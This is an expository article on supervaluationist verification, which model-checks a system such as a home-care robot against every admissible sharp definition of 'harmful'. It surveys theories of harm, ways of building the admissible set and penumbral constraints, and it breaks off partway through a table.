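# Supervaluationist verification of harm: checking a system against every admissible sharp definition

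## What does it mean to verify a vague harm requirement?

Supervaluationist verification is a way of checking a computer system against a requirement that contains a vague word, in this case the requirement that the system never do anything harmful. A mathematical proof that a system meets this requirement needs a definition of "harmful" that settles every case, and ordinary usage doesn't provide one. Supervaluationist verification therefore checks the system against every reasonable definition and counts it as verified only if it passes all of them. The name comes from supervaluationism, a theory in the philosophy of language, and the checking comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about how programs behave.

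Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI show why we might need to verify a vague harm requirement. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* bases the guarantee on a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to that model. If the specification has to rule out harm, somebody must first define "harm" formally.

### Borderline cases and sharp definitions

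A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some cases look borderline only because the test at hand is crude. The entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese but can compute his body mass index. But there may be boys whose status no measurement would settle, because the concept of obesity is itself vague. "Harmful" is vague in this second way. Suppose a care robot serves lunch an hour late and its client spends the hour hungry and cross. We could know everything about that hour and still not know whether to call it a harm.

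Vagueness differs from ambiguity. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which she meant. She cannot settle whether a seventeen-year-old is a child just by declaring what she means. If she announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen, her listeners will take her to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

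Vague words also give rise to the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into a non-child. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a person who is 36,500 days old is also a child. Philosophers called epistemicists conclude that childhood ends on an exact day, but that nobody can know which. Others give borderline statements an intermediate degree of truth. Fuzzy logic, a form of this second approach, dominates among computer scientists according to *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023), while many philosophers favour supervaluationism.

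Van Fraassen (1966) introduced the supervaluationist technique in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* to deal with names that refer to nothing, rather than with vague terms. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems neither true nor false, since Pegasus does not exist. Van Fraassen considers every way of arbitrarily giving such sentences a truth-value, and keeps only what all these assignments have in common. Some make the sentence about the hind leg true and others make it false, so it stays without a truth-value. But "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true, because every assignment makes one half of it true.

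Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gave vague words the same treatment. On Fine's account, "Yul Brynner is bald" is true, "Mick Jagger is bald" is false, and "Herbert is bald" is indefinite because Herbert is a borderline case. An exact version of "bald" may count Herbert as bald or not, but it must count Brynner as bald and Jagger as not bald. This restriction matters a good deal for harm. Such an exact version of a word is a *precisification*, or sharp definition, which puts every case either inside or outside the word and leaves the clear cases unchanged. The sharp definitions that are reasonable for the purpose at hand form the *admissible set*. A sentence is *supertrue* if it is true under every admissible definition, *superfalse* if it is false under every admissible definition, and otherwise neither. Fine proposes that, for a vague sentence, truth is supertruth.

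Fine officially leaves admissibility undefined, so anyone who applies the theory to harm has to say where the admissible set comes from. The set need not come from vagueness alone. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) applies the same scheme to rival moral theories. On its reading, it is true that we must not torture babies, assuming this holds on every admissible moral theory, whereas a trolley problem has no settled answer if the theories give different verdicts. Disagreement about harm involves both vagueness and moral disagreement. People may differ on how bad a bruise must be before it counts as harm, and on whether a lie that spares someone's feelings is the sort of thing that harms at all.

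### Models, runs and counterexamples

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, define verification as assessing whether a system meets its requirements. Formal verification does this mathematically. They use *model checking*, an automatic, exhaustive test of whether all runs of a system model meet a formally stated requirement. A *run* is a sequence of states that represents one possible course of the system's behaviour.

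In the standard form that Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities*, set out, a system model has four main ingredients:

- a finite set of states;
- a relation that fixes which states can follow which;
- one or more starting states;
- labels for the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "the fridge door is open".

Requirements are written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language that adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Never harmful" becomes "always not harmful", in symbols □¬harmful. The model meets the requirement if every run does. A single run that breaks the requirement, called a *counterexample*, shows that the model fails it.

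In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked the rules that govern the Care-O-bot, a robotic assistant that the University of Hertfordshire keeps in an ordinary suburban house. The robot has 31 default behaviours with priorities, and the resulting model has 130,593 reachable states. One property they tested was that if the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet alerted the user, the robot will at some point go to the living room and afterwards announce that the door is open. The checker returned "false" after about eleven seconds. The team expected this because answering the doorbell has a higher priority, so the robot may do that instead. When they added the condition that the robot has already scheduled the fridge alert, the property was true, since nothing can interrupt that behaviour once it starts.

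A proof of this kind holds only for the model that was checked, and may fail for a more realistic one. An earlier model of the same robot assumed that the doorbell never rang. When Dixon and colleagues allowed the doorbell, the television and the other sensors to change at any moment, they could no longer prove any of the properties that had held before.

Dixon and colleagues explain safety as the robot doing nothing that "(unnecessarily) endangers the person". The seven properties they then check concern the fridge, the kitchen, the sofa and the robot's tray, and none mentions danger or harm. This is because a model checker works on labels, and somebody must first decide which states should have the label "unnecessarily endangers the person".

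### The usual remedy: one threshold

Engineers usually replace a vague word in a requirement with a number. UT Austin's *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, a piece of teaching material, rejects the specification "The line must shut down if the machine gets hot" and accepts one that requires the line to shut down when the compressor's internal temperature exceeds 150 °F. Robotics follows the same practice, but not consistently. One requirement in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) forbids the robot to close its hand when the human is "too close", while the next limits joint speed to less than 0.25 radians per second. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015) defines closeness with a number, so the test fails if the robot closes its hand when the person's hand is within 0.05 metres of it.

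Adding more levels does not help with the underlying difficulty. The nuclear inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts radiation readings into green, amber and red, and halts to await retrieval once its dose passes a critical threshold. The amber band is a sensible warning, but sharp boundaries still separate it from green and red.

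A single threshold for harm can hide how much a verification result depends on where the threshold is set. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* describes a home-care robot that brings food to a person with limited mobility, clears the table and checks the fridge door and the taps. Suppose the designers of a similar robot rate the severity of every outcome in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Everyone agrees that outcomes rated 2 or less, such as a lukewarm supper, are harmless, and that outcomes rated 7 or more, such as a broken hip, are harmful. The worst outcome the robot can reach has severity 5. If the specification defines "harmful" as severity 6 or more, a model checker proves that the robot is never harmful. If it defines "harmful" as severity 5 or more, the same checker produces a counterexample. The robot and its runs are the same in both cases, and the meaning of "harmful"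 gives no reason to choose 6 over 5.

A certificate that reads "proved never harmful" does not show how much the result depended on the chosen definition. Readers will take "harmful" in its ordinary sense, while the proof uses it as a technical term. The choice is also open to abuse, because a developer who already knows that the agent's worst outcome is a 5 has an incentive to set the threshold for harm at 6. Possible definitions can differ widely. For the rule that only rich people may invest in a certain fund, UT Austin's material gives three possible readings of "rich": a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million, and an annual income above $1 million.

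Thresholds are not always arbitrary. A temperature limit may mark the point at which a seal fails. UT Austin's retirement rule, which requires age plus years of service to reach 80, creates an entitlement, and there is no prior fact about who has "worked here a long time" for it to get wrong. The objection applies when a requirement gets its authority from the vague word itself. People want systems that do not harm them, and a numerical threshold is only a substitute that someone chose for that requirement.

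### Three verdicts

Supervaluationist verification keeps the thresholds and drops the choice between them. Let *D* be the admissible set, which must contain at least one definition. Let *M* be the system model. For each definition *d* in *D*, let φ(*d*) be the requirement with "harmful" understood according to *d*. Each φ(*d*) is an ordinary exact requirement, so *M* either meets it or does not, and there are three possible results:

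- *M* is *verified* if it meets φ(*d*) for every *d* in *D*.
- *M* is *refuted* if it meets φ(*d*) for no *d* in *D*.
- *M* is *indeterminate* if it meets φ(*d*) for some *d* in *D* and fails it for others.

In Fine's terms, the sentence "every run of *M* meets the requirement" is supertrue in the first case, superfalse in the second and neither in the third.

"Refuted" means that the system has at least one harmful run under each admissible definition *d*. A single harmful run is enough to fail φ(*d*), so a refuted system may still behave well on nearly all its runs.

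For the home-care agent, let the admissible definitions be those of the form "harmful if severity is at least *t*". Severity 2 is clearly harmless, so *t* must be at least 3, and severity 7 is clearly harmful, so *t* can be at most 7. That leaves *t* = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Now suppose there are three versions of the agent, which differ in the worst outcome they can reach.

| System | Worst reachable severity | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 7 | Verdict |
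|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | meets | meets | meets | meets | meets | verified |
| B | 5 | fails | fails | fails | meets | meets | indeterminate |
| C | 8 | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | refuted |

The requirement contains the word "never", so only the worst severity a system can reach matters. A system meets φ(*t*) exactly when that severity is below *t*. A system is therefore verified if its worst severity is 2 or less, refuted if it is 7 or more, and indeterminate if it is from 3 to 6.

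System B's designers know exactly what it can do, and the worst thing it can do is a 5. The verdict is indeterminate because reasonable definitions of "harmful" differ on whether a 5 counts, so more testing of B will not settle it.

If the designers adopted only the strictest threshold, *t* = 3, they would verify exactly the same systems, because on a single severity scale a system that passes at 3 also passes at every higher threshold. But they would fail both B and C without distinguishing them, even though B does nothing that everyone calls harmful and C can break someone's hip. This approach also works only if definitions can be ordered from strict to lenient, and rival views of harm often cannot be.

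### Where the scheme comes from

A brief search found no published tool or paper that applies this scheme to harm, though several recent works come close. The approach is best seen as a combination of two existing parts, the supervaluationist account of vague language and the model checking of programs.

The most closely related formalism is standpoint logic, which, according to *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* (2024), arose as a way to interpret languages in the presence of vagueness. It gives each standpoint a set of precisifications. Gigante, Gómez Álvarez and Lyon (2023) combined it with LTL in *Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic*. In their example, Germany calls a medical device safe only if it has passed testing, while Italy also accepts a device as safe by comparison with a similar, tested one. Their logic can express that a claim holds from every standpoint, which is close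 to supertruth, or from at least one. Aghamov and colleagues later supplied a model-checking algorithm for logics of this family. In their setting, though, each agent has its own transition system, so the agents can differ about how events may unfold. The home-care agent has one set of runs, and the definitions differ only about which outcomes on those runs are harmful.

Supervaluationism has also been used in data engineering. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) applies it to a data store with several branches, where one branch may support a sentence such as "revenue exceeds X" and another may refute it.

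Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, also start from several readings of one requirement, but they try to reduce them to one. Their tool, VERIMED, has a language model independently translate each requirement into formal logic five times, then uses a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced translations that disagreed. For example, the translations of a permitted temperature range for the dialysis fluid differed on whether 33 °C and 40 °C themselves are allowed. The language model then rewrites the requirement until all the translations agree, which happened for all 12. This seems the right procedure for the endpoints of a temperature range, because the manufacturer can say what it meant. Applying it to "the agent shall never harm the client" would probably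 produce one more threshold.

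## Which sharp definitions of harm are admissible?

The five definitions for the home-care agent differ only in their threshold on a single severity scale. People who disagree about harm usually disagree about more than the threshold, so the admissible set for a real system needs definitions of several kinds.

### What can vary between definitions

Definitions can differ in their baseline, the situation we compare with the person's actual one. If the agent serves lunch an hour late, the client is worse off than she would be with a punctual agent, but better off than with nobody to cook. The baseline often depends on what people can expect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a customer who leaves no tip. Saying that the customer harmed the waiter sounds natural in the United States, where a waiter's income depends on tips, but not in European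 countries where waiters don't expect them.

Definitions also differ in which interests they count. A bruise affects the client's body, a camera in the bathroom affects her privacy, and an unwanted subscription affects her bank balance. A severity scale that covers only injuries will score the camera and the subscription as zero.

Omissions are harder to classify. If the agent fails to remind the client to take her tablets, whether this harms her seems to depend on whether reminding her was the agent's job. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a similar example. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she merely fails to benefit him, but if she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she harms him by keeping them.

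Finally, some people would count risk as harm. If the agent leaves a pan on a hot ring and nothing catches fire, they would still say it harmed the client by putting her in danger. A model checker covers every run, so if the kitchen burns down on even one, the system fails "never harmful" however unlikely that run is. Counting risk as harm therefore changes the result only when the model leaves out the fire, for example because it represents the hot ring but not what happens to the kitchen.

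### The main accounts of harm

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) distinguishes being in a harmed state from harming someone. A broken nose is a harm even if nobody caused it. A requirement on an AI agent concerns harming, so it has to specify both what counts as a harmed state and when the agent is responsible for one.

On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than before. This awkwardly implies that someone born with a painful condition suffers no harm, because she has never been better off. On the non-comparative account, a person suffers harm if she is badly off. Unruh's counterexample is a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug and loses a few points. She isn't badly off, but she seems to have suffered harm. Unruh's hybrid account counts both ill-being and a loss of well-being as harm.

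The most widely held view is the counterfactual account, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. They choose a default action *ā* for comparison and ask how much better the person would have fared under it. If the agent did *a* and the outcome was *y*, then, leaving out the context, the harm is

h(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* would have followed *ā*, given *a* and *y*) × max{0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*)}

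where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*\* of the default action. The "max" ensures that only comparisons in which she would have done better add to the harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. But compared with no treatment, the first has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

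Beckers and colleagues use a default utility *d* instead of a default action, and a more refined notion of cause. They say an action harms a person if her outcome is worse than *d* and taking that action instead of some alternative caused her to get that outcome instead of a better one. They test this on a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. Their definition allows some actual facts to be held fixed, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. They call a harm strict if the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

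### A crash on which the accounts disagree

Beckers and colleagues also describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit the other car within 8 seconds, but the standard for handing control to the driver, Bob, allows him 10 seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence, which hurts Bob less badly than the collision would have. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both the fence and the other car. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

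| Definition | Comparison | Did the car harm Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Made him worse off than before | 0.5 with 1 | yes |
| Counterfactual, default action "do nothing" | 0.5 with 0 | no |
| Counterfactual, default action "alert Bob" | 0.5 with 1, if Bob is right about his driving | yes |
| Beckers and colleagues, harm with *d* = 1 | 0.5 with 1, holding fixed that the cars did not collide | yes |
| Beckers and colleagues, strict harm, if the only alternative was to do nothing | as above, but doing nothing would have led to 0 | no |

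The manufacturer and Bob can choose different definitions, and only the manufacturer's clears the car. Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle the dispute, but they think their analysis is useful because it shows that the two sides differ precisely on whether alerting Bob was one of the car's options.

We cannot rank these definitions from strict to lenient. If Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, he harms Robin on the simple counterfactual account, since Robin would have been better off with the clubs. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, he does not harm Robin, provided the default is that Robin has no clubs. With the heart attack and the cannonball, the verdicts are reversed. Since neither account is always stricter, an engineer cannot save effort by checking only one of them.

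The causal accounts also conflict with each other. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a different sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had attempted the rescue. They think the officer did not harm the soldier. They object that the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer did, because it lets us hold fixed that the other sharpshooter never fired.

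A theory of harm may not yet be a sharp definition. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he would not. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) similarly argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves it extremely indeterminate how good or bad any event is for a person. The same difficulty arises on a small scale in model checking. A system model may allow several runs after the agent's alternative action, and the client may do better on some than on others. The engineers then have to choose whether to compare her actual outcome with her outcome on the best run, the worst, or something in between, and each choice gives a different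 sharp definition.

### Clear cases from law and policy

One way to build the admissible set is to start from cases that a law or policy already treats as clear. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act, and they note that stakeholders had asked the European Commission for a definition. The Act adopted in 2024 still doesn't define harm. Its Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

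The Commission explains in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that such harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. It asks authorities to consider, among other things, how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are. It gives no formula for weighing these factors, but it gives examples. In one, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not likely to cause significant harm, even though stopping is unpleasant.

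Engineers could treat such examples as fixed and admit every way of weighing the factors that agrees with them. Authority over which definitions are admissible would then lie with the legislature and ultimately with the courts, since the guidelines are not binding. This would prevent a developer from quietly dropping an inconvenient definition. But Article 5 sets the threshold for banning manipulative practices, and most harm, such as a care robot dropping its client, doesn't involve manipulation. Definitions fitted to "significant harm" may also miss many small harms, as well as any kind of harm the legislators did not think of.

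### Stakeholders and their standpoints

Another way is to ask the people the system affects. Standpoint semantics suits this well because each standpoint is a set of precisifications, so nobody needs to have an exact definition in mind. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* sets out a version in which a claim holds from a standpoint if it is true under every precisification in that standpoint, and a universal standpoint includes all the precisifications in the model.

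Suppose the home-care client can accept any threshold for harm from 3 to 5, and the company that supplies the agent can accept any from 5 to 7. An agent whose worst reachable severity is 4 passes at thresholds 5, 6 and 7 but fails at 3 and 4. It is therefore verified on the company's thresholds and indeterminate on the client's. Combining all the thresholds gives the set from 3 to 7, on which the agent is also indeterminate. If the engineers kept only the thresholds both parties accept, only 5 would remain and the agent would be verified, but they would have discarded two of the client's three reasonable thresholds.

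Whoever lists the stakeholders has authority over which definitions of harm are admissible. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them for people of colour, and concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks. Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by protection. Amazon had settled the system's parameters with the contractors who intended to use it, while the ACLU was concerned with people it might misidentify. If only Amazon and its contractors had supplied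 definitions, the ACLU's would have been missing.

Some affected people are easy to leave out, such as visitors to the house or a client with advanced dementia. Stakeholders can also exaggerate. A system that fails even one admissible definition cannot be verified, so a competitor could block a product by professing an absurdly strict view of harm. Someone therefore has to judge which standpoints are reasonable. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that purely quantitative thresholds can settle such conflicts, and propose ways for people to register dissent during design, training and deployment. Their proposal fits an admissible set fairly well, because a dissenter can ask for another definition without persuading everyone else to give up theirs.

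### Labelled examples

Machine learning offers a more mechanical way to build an admissible set. In the 1970s Tom Mitchell introduced the *version space*, the set of all classifiers in a given family *H* that correctly label every example in a given collection. We would ask people to label clear cases of harm and clear cases of harmlessness, then keep every classifier in *H* that gets all of them right.

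The home-care thresholds are a small version space. If *H* contains only rules of the form "harmful if severity is at least *t*", and people label severity 2 harmless and severity 7 harmful, the thresholds consistent with those labels are 3 through 7. Mitchell's method stores only the most general of these, *t* = 3, and the most specific, *t* = 7, because everything between them is also in the set.

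The result depends heavily on *H*. Suppose *H* contained every way of sorting the eleven severity levels into harmful and harmless that agrees with the two labels. Nine levels would be left open, giving 2⁹ = 512 definitions. Under some of these, severity 0 is harmful and severity 10 is not. Any agent that can reach severity 0, perhaps by doing nothing, would fail some definitions. Labels alone therefore don't restrict *H* enough, and we need either a narrower family of definitions or rules that every admissible definition must obey, such as "whatever is worse than a harm is a harm".

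The engineers who choose *H* have as much authority over which definitions are admissible as the people who choose and label the examples, but outsiders are less likely to notice it. If the input to the classifiers records injuries but not privacy, no classifier in the version space can label the camera in the bathroom harmful on privacy grounds. If one labeller calls a case harmful and another calls it harmless, no classifier agrees with both, so the version space is empty. The natural response is to use only the unanimous labels and leave the disputed cases open, since those are presumably the borderline ones.

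### Rival theories of harm

We could also take the competing theories of harm as the admissible set, much as List and colleagues do with moral theories. This is the best way to capture disagreement about baselines and causes, which a severity scale hides. To turn each theory into a sharp definition, we would still need to specify details such as a default action, a default utility or a level below which someone counts as badly off.

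The main difficulty is that a precisification must classify the clear cases correctly, and theories of harm tend not to. If Batman's heart attack is a clear case of harm, the simple counterfactual account is not a precisification of "harm". The temporal account fails in the same way if the person born in pain is a clear case. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it. If critics are right about every theory, a strict test would leave no admissible definitions.

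A better approach is to overrule each theory on the clear cases and follow it on the rest. If we patch the counterfactual account so that the heart attack counts as a harm, it still gives an exact answer about Bob and the safety fence. An admissible definition only has to sort cases reasonably, so the patched account can qualify even though the patch explains nothing and would make it a poor philosophical theory.

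This method gives authority to whoever decides which philosophers' theories to include. The list of theories also keeps changing. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg defend another account, based on negative influence on well-being, against both the counterfactual and the causal accounts. Alastair Norcross denies that there are fundamental facts about which acts harm whom, a view that *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes. Philosophers also argue mostly about the structure of harm, so we can't use their theories to decide how bad a bruise must be to count as harm.

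Combining these methods seems sensible in practice. Law and unanimous labels can supply the clear cases, and stakeholders and theories can supply the definitions of harm that verdicts on the remaining cases depend on.

### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

An admissible set can leave out reasonable definitions or include unreasonable ones. The three versions of the home-care agent show the consequences of each mistake.

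| Thresholds in the set | A (worst severity 2) | B (worst severity 5) | C (worst severity 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | verified | verified | refuted |
| 3 to 7 | verified | indeterminate | refuted |
| 1 to 10 | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |

If the set contains only the thresholds 6 and 7, B gets a certificate although it is harmful under three reasonable definitions. If the set contains every threshold from 1 to 10, even A fails under the strictest definitions, and C, which can break someone's hip, passes under the most lenient.

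Adding a definition can turn "verified" or "refuted" into "indeterminate", but never the reverse. It also can't turn "verified" into "refuted", because the system still passes under all the old definitions. So a developer who wants a certificate has a reason to keep the set of admissible definitions small.

An overly narrow set of definitions is harder to notice than an overly wide one, which makes so many verdicts indeterminate that somebody will ask why. Suppose an agent locks the front door to stop its client from wandering off, and every definition in the set concerns physical injury. The agent passes them all, and nothing in the proof shows that the set lacks a definition on which locking someone in is harmful. Because "admissible" is itself vague, some definitions will be doubtful however we build the set. For a safety requirement, it seems better to include a doubtful definition than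 to leave it out, at least until the set becomes so wide that nothing passes.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. If so, choosing definitions more carefully would not make a specification complete.

Young assumes a "ground truth" *O* that classifies each state as harmful or not, and writes *I* for the information in the specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether a state is harmful before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that, whenever the ground truth is external to the specification,

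I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*).

In the proof sketch, *O* contains information that is not in *I* because *O* is external. But a perfect specification would make the two quantities equal, so *I* would fully determine *O*. Young concludes that these two claims contradict each other, so the inequality must be strict.

This does not follow, because whether something is external depends on where it comes from, while mutual information depends on how well one thing predicts another. Suppose an independent safety board defines an outcome as harmful exactly when its severity is at least 5, and the engineers copy this rule into their specification. The board's rule is external to the specification, but if half of the outcomes are harmful, H(*O*) is 1 bit, and the specification supplies all of it. If "external" instead means containing information that the specification lacks, the premise assumes what the theorem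 is supposed to prove.

The strict inequality also fails when nothing in the domain is harmful, because H(*O*) is then 0 and mutual information is never negative. When Young turns to testing the theorem, the inequality becomes I(*O*; *I*) ≤ H(*O*), which is true of any two random variables, so no measurement could refute it. Young illustrates the test with 1,000 medical triage scenarios, where the human labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system's predictions share only 0.4 bits with them. Such a gap would show that one specification is imperfect, but not that every specification must be.

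Young also introduces "semantic entropy", which comes closer to vagueness. A concept has a set of possible meanings, such as physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage for "harm", and each meaning *m* has a probability P(*m*). The semantic entropy is −Σ P(*m*) log P(*m*), which is zero if only one meaning is possible and 1 bit if there are two equally likely meanings. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the ground truth when semantic entropy is above zero. In support, Young infers I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*) from H(*O*) > 0, which repeats the earlier mistake. Young concedes that critics could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

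Other work supports the worry better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the reward functions that guide AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would prescribe the right behaviour in every state of the world, but real contracts leave gaps, and reward functions are likewise "unintentionally and unavoidably" misspecified. This claim concerns what people can foresee and write down, so it doesn't depend on a theorem about entropy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness to closure, which means fixing a specification once and for all, and explicitly does not claim that values resist formal representation.

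Supervaluationist verification avoids part of the problem because, on Fine's account, borderline outcomes have no true classification for a specification to miss. The engineers still have to capture the reasonable readings of "harmful", and they can overlook one. Model checking won't reveal the omission, because it covers only the definitions they supply.

They should therefore publish the set with the verdict, and repeat the check when somebody proposes a reasonable reading that the set lacks. A system that passed last year may then become indeterminate even though its behaviour has not changed, because people have started to recognise a kind of harm that none of the earlier definitions covered.

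## What must every admissible definition agree on?

Most of the 512 definitions that fit two labelled severities are ones nobody who understands "harmful" could hold. To exclude them, we need *penumbral constraints*, which are rules that every admissible definition must obey even in the word's borderline region, or penumbra.

### Fine's examples

Fine introduces the idea with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is indefinite, and so is "The blob is red". But "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words puts the blob under both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because some sharpenings put the blob under both words and others don't. Both sentences join two indefinite halves with "and", but only the first is false, so the values of the halves don't determine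 the value of the whole sentence.

Similar connections hold between the borderline cases of a single word. If Herbert counts as bald, then a man with fewer hairs must too. Fine also imagines several pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of "rightful monarch". It is false that all of them are the rightful monarch, since there can be only one.

Fine requires only that an admissible sharpening respect these connections and leave the clear cases unchanged. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, reports the objection that this requirement gives little guidance on which sharpenings are acceptable. For "harmful", it gives no guidance until somebody writes the connections down.

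### Four constraints on "harmful"

Let H(*x*) mean that outcome *x* is harmful, and let *x* ⪰ *y* mean that *x* is at least as bad as *y* in every respect relevant to harm. *Monotonicity* is the rule that anything at least as bad as a harm is a harm:

∀*x* ∀*y* ((H(*y*) ∧ *x* ⪰ *y*) → H(*x*))

Every admissible definition must agree that if a bruise that lasts a day is a harm, so is a worse bruise that lasts a week. *A Theory of Vague Adjectives Grounded in Relevant Observables* (Bennett, 2006) applies the same rule to words like "tall", but only when comparing things of the same kind, because even a small giraffe is taller than a tall woman. Comparisons of harm must similarly account for a client's condition, because a missed lunch is worse for a client with diabetes than for a healthy one.

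*Parity* is the rule that relevantly identical cases get the same label:

∀*x* ∀*y* ((*x* ⪰ *y* ∧ *y* ⪰ *x*) → (H(*x*) ↔ H(*y*)))

Parity follows from monotonicity, applied once in each direction. It is still worth stating separately, because people can accept it without agreeing on how to rank outcomes that differ.

*Exclusion* is the rule that nothing is both harmful and harmless. With L(*x*) for "*x* is harmless", the formula is:

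∀*x* ¬(H(*x*) ∧ L(*x*))

If "harmless" just means "not harmful", it is a truth of logic that nothing is both harmful and harmless. The rule places a further constraint on definitions if "harmless" has its own threshold, so that a trivial nuisance could be neither. Bennett treats "tall" and "short" this way, requiring the height above which a person is tall to be greater than the height below which a person is short.

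*Coordination* links "harmful" to stronger expressions built from it. With S(*x*) for "*x* is seriously harmful", the formula is:

∀*x* (S(*x*) → H(*x*))

Bennett has a matching rule that whatever is very tall is tall. Not every modifier works like this. Bennett points out that a rubber duck isn't a duck. Similarly, a potential harm need not be a harm.

Exclusion and coordination involve more than one word, so engineers can't sharpen "harmful" by itself. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* explains that each admissible precisification sharpens the whole vocabulary at once and keeps related words consistent. If the requirement uses "harmful", "harmless" and "seriously harmful", a definition *d* in the admissible set therefore has to settle all three together. One simple method is to define two words by one threshold. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a formalisation of Fine's theory,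 does this for colours by making everything above the threshold pink and everything else red, so nothing can be both.

### How many definitions the constraints remove

In the home-care example, severities 3, 4, 5 and 6 are borderline. If we can label each one freely, there are 2⁴ = 16 definitions. One of them counts 3 and 5 as harmful but not 4 and 6. Monotonicity rules it out, along with every other definition that counts one severity as harmful but not a higher one. This leaves five definitions, one for each threshold from *t* = 3 to *t* = 7.

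Parity removes definitions that depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the model also records whether the client was in the kitchen or the living room. The four borderline severities then give eight outcomes and 2⁸ = 256 labellings. If the room makes no difference to harm, parity reduces the labellings to 16, and monotonicity again leaves 5.

Suppose an outcome is harmless if its severity is at most *u*, where *u* can be any whole number from 2 to 6. Exclusion requires *u* to be below *t*, which removes 10 of the 25 pairs of *t* and *u* and leaves 15. Coordination removes fewer pairs. If "seriously harmful" can start at any whole-number severity from 5 to 9, coordination removes only the 3 of 25 pairs in which serious harm starts at a lower severity than harm.

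The reduction grows quickly when outcomes vary in more than one respect. If the borderline outcomes have a severity from 3 to 6 and last a minute, an hour, a day or a week, they form a 4-by-4 grid of 16 outcomes, which we could label in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. The table shows one labelling that obeys monotonicity.

| Severity | A minute | An hour | A day | A week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | not harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
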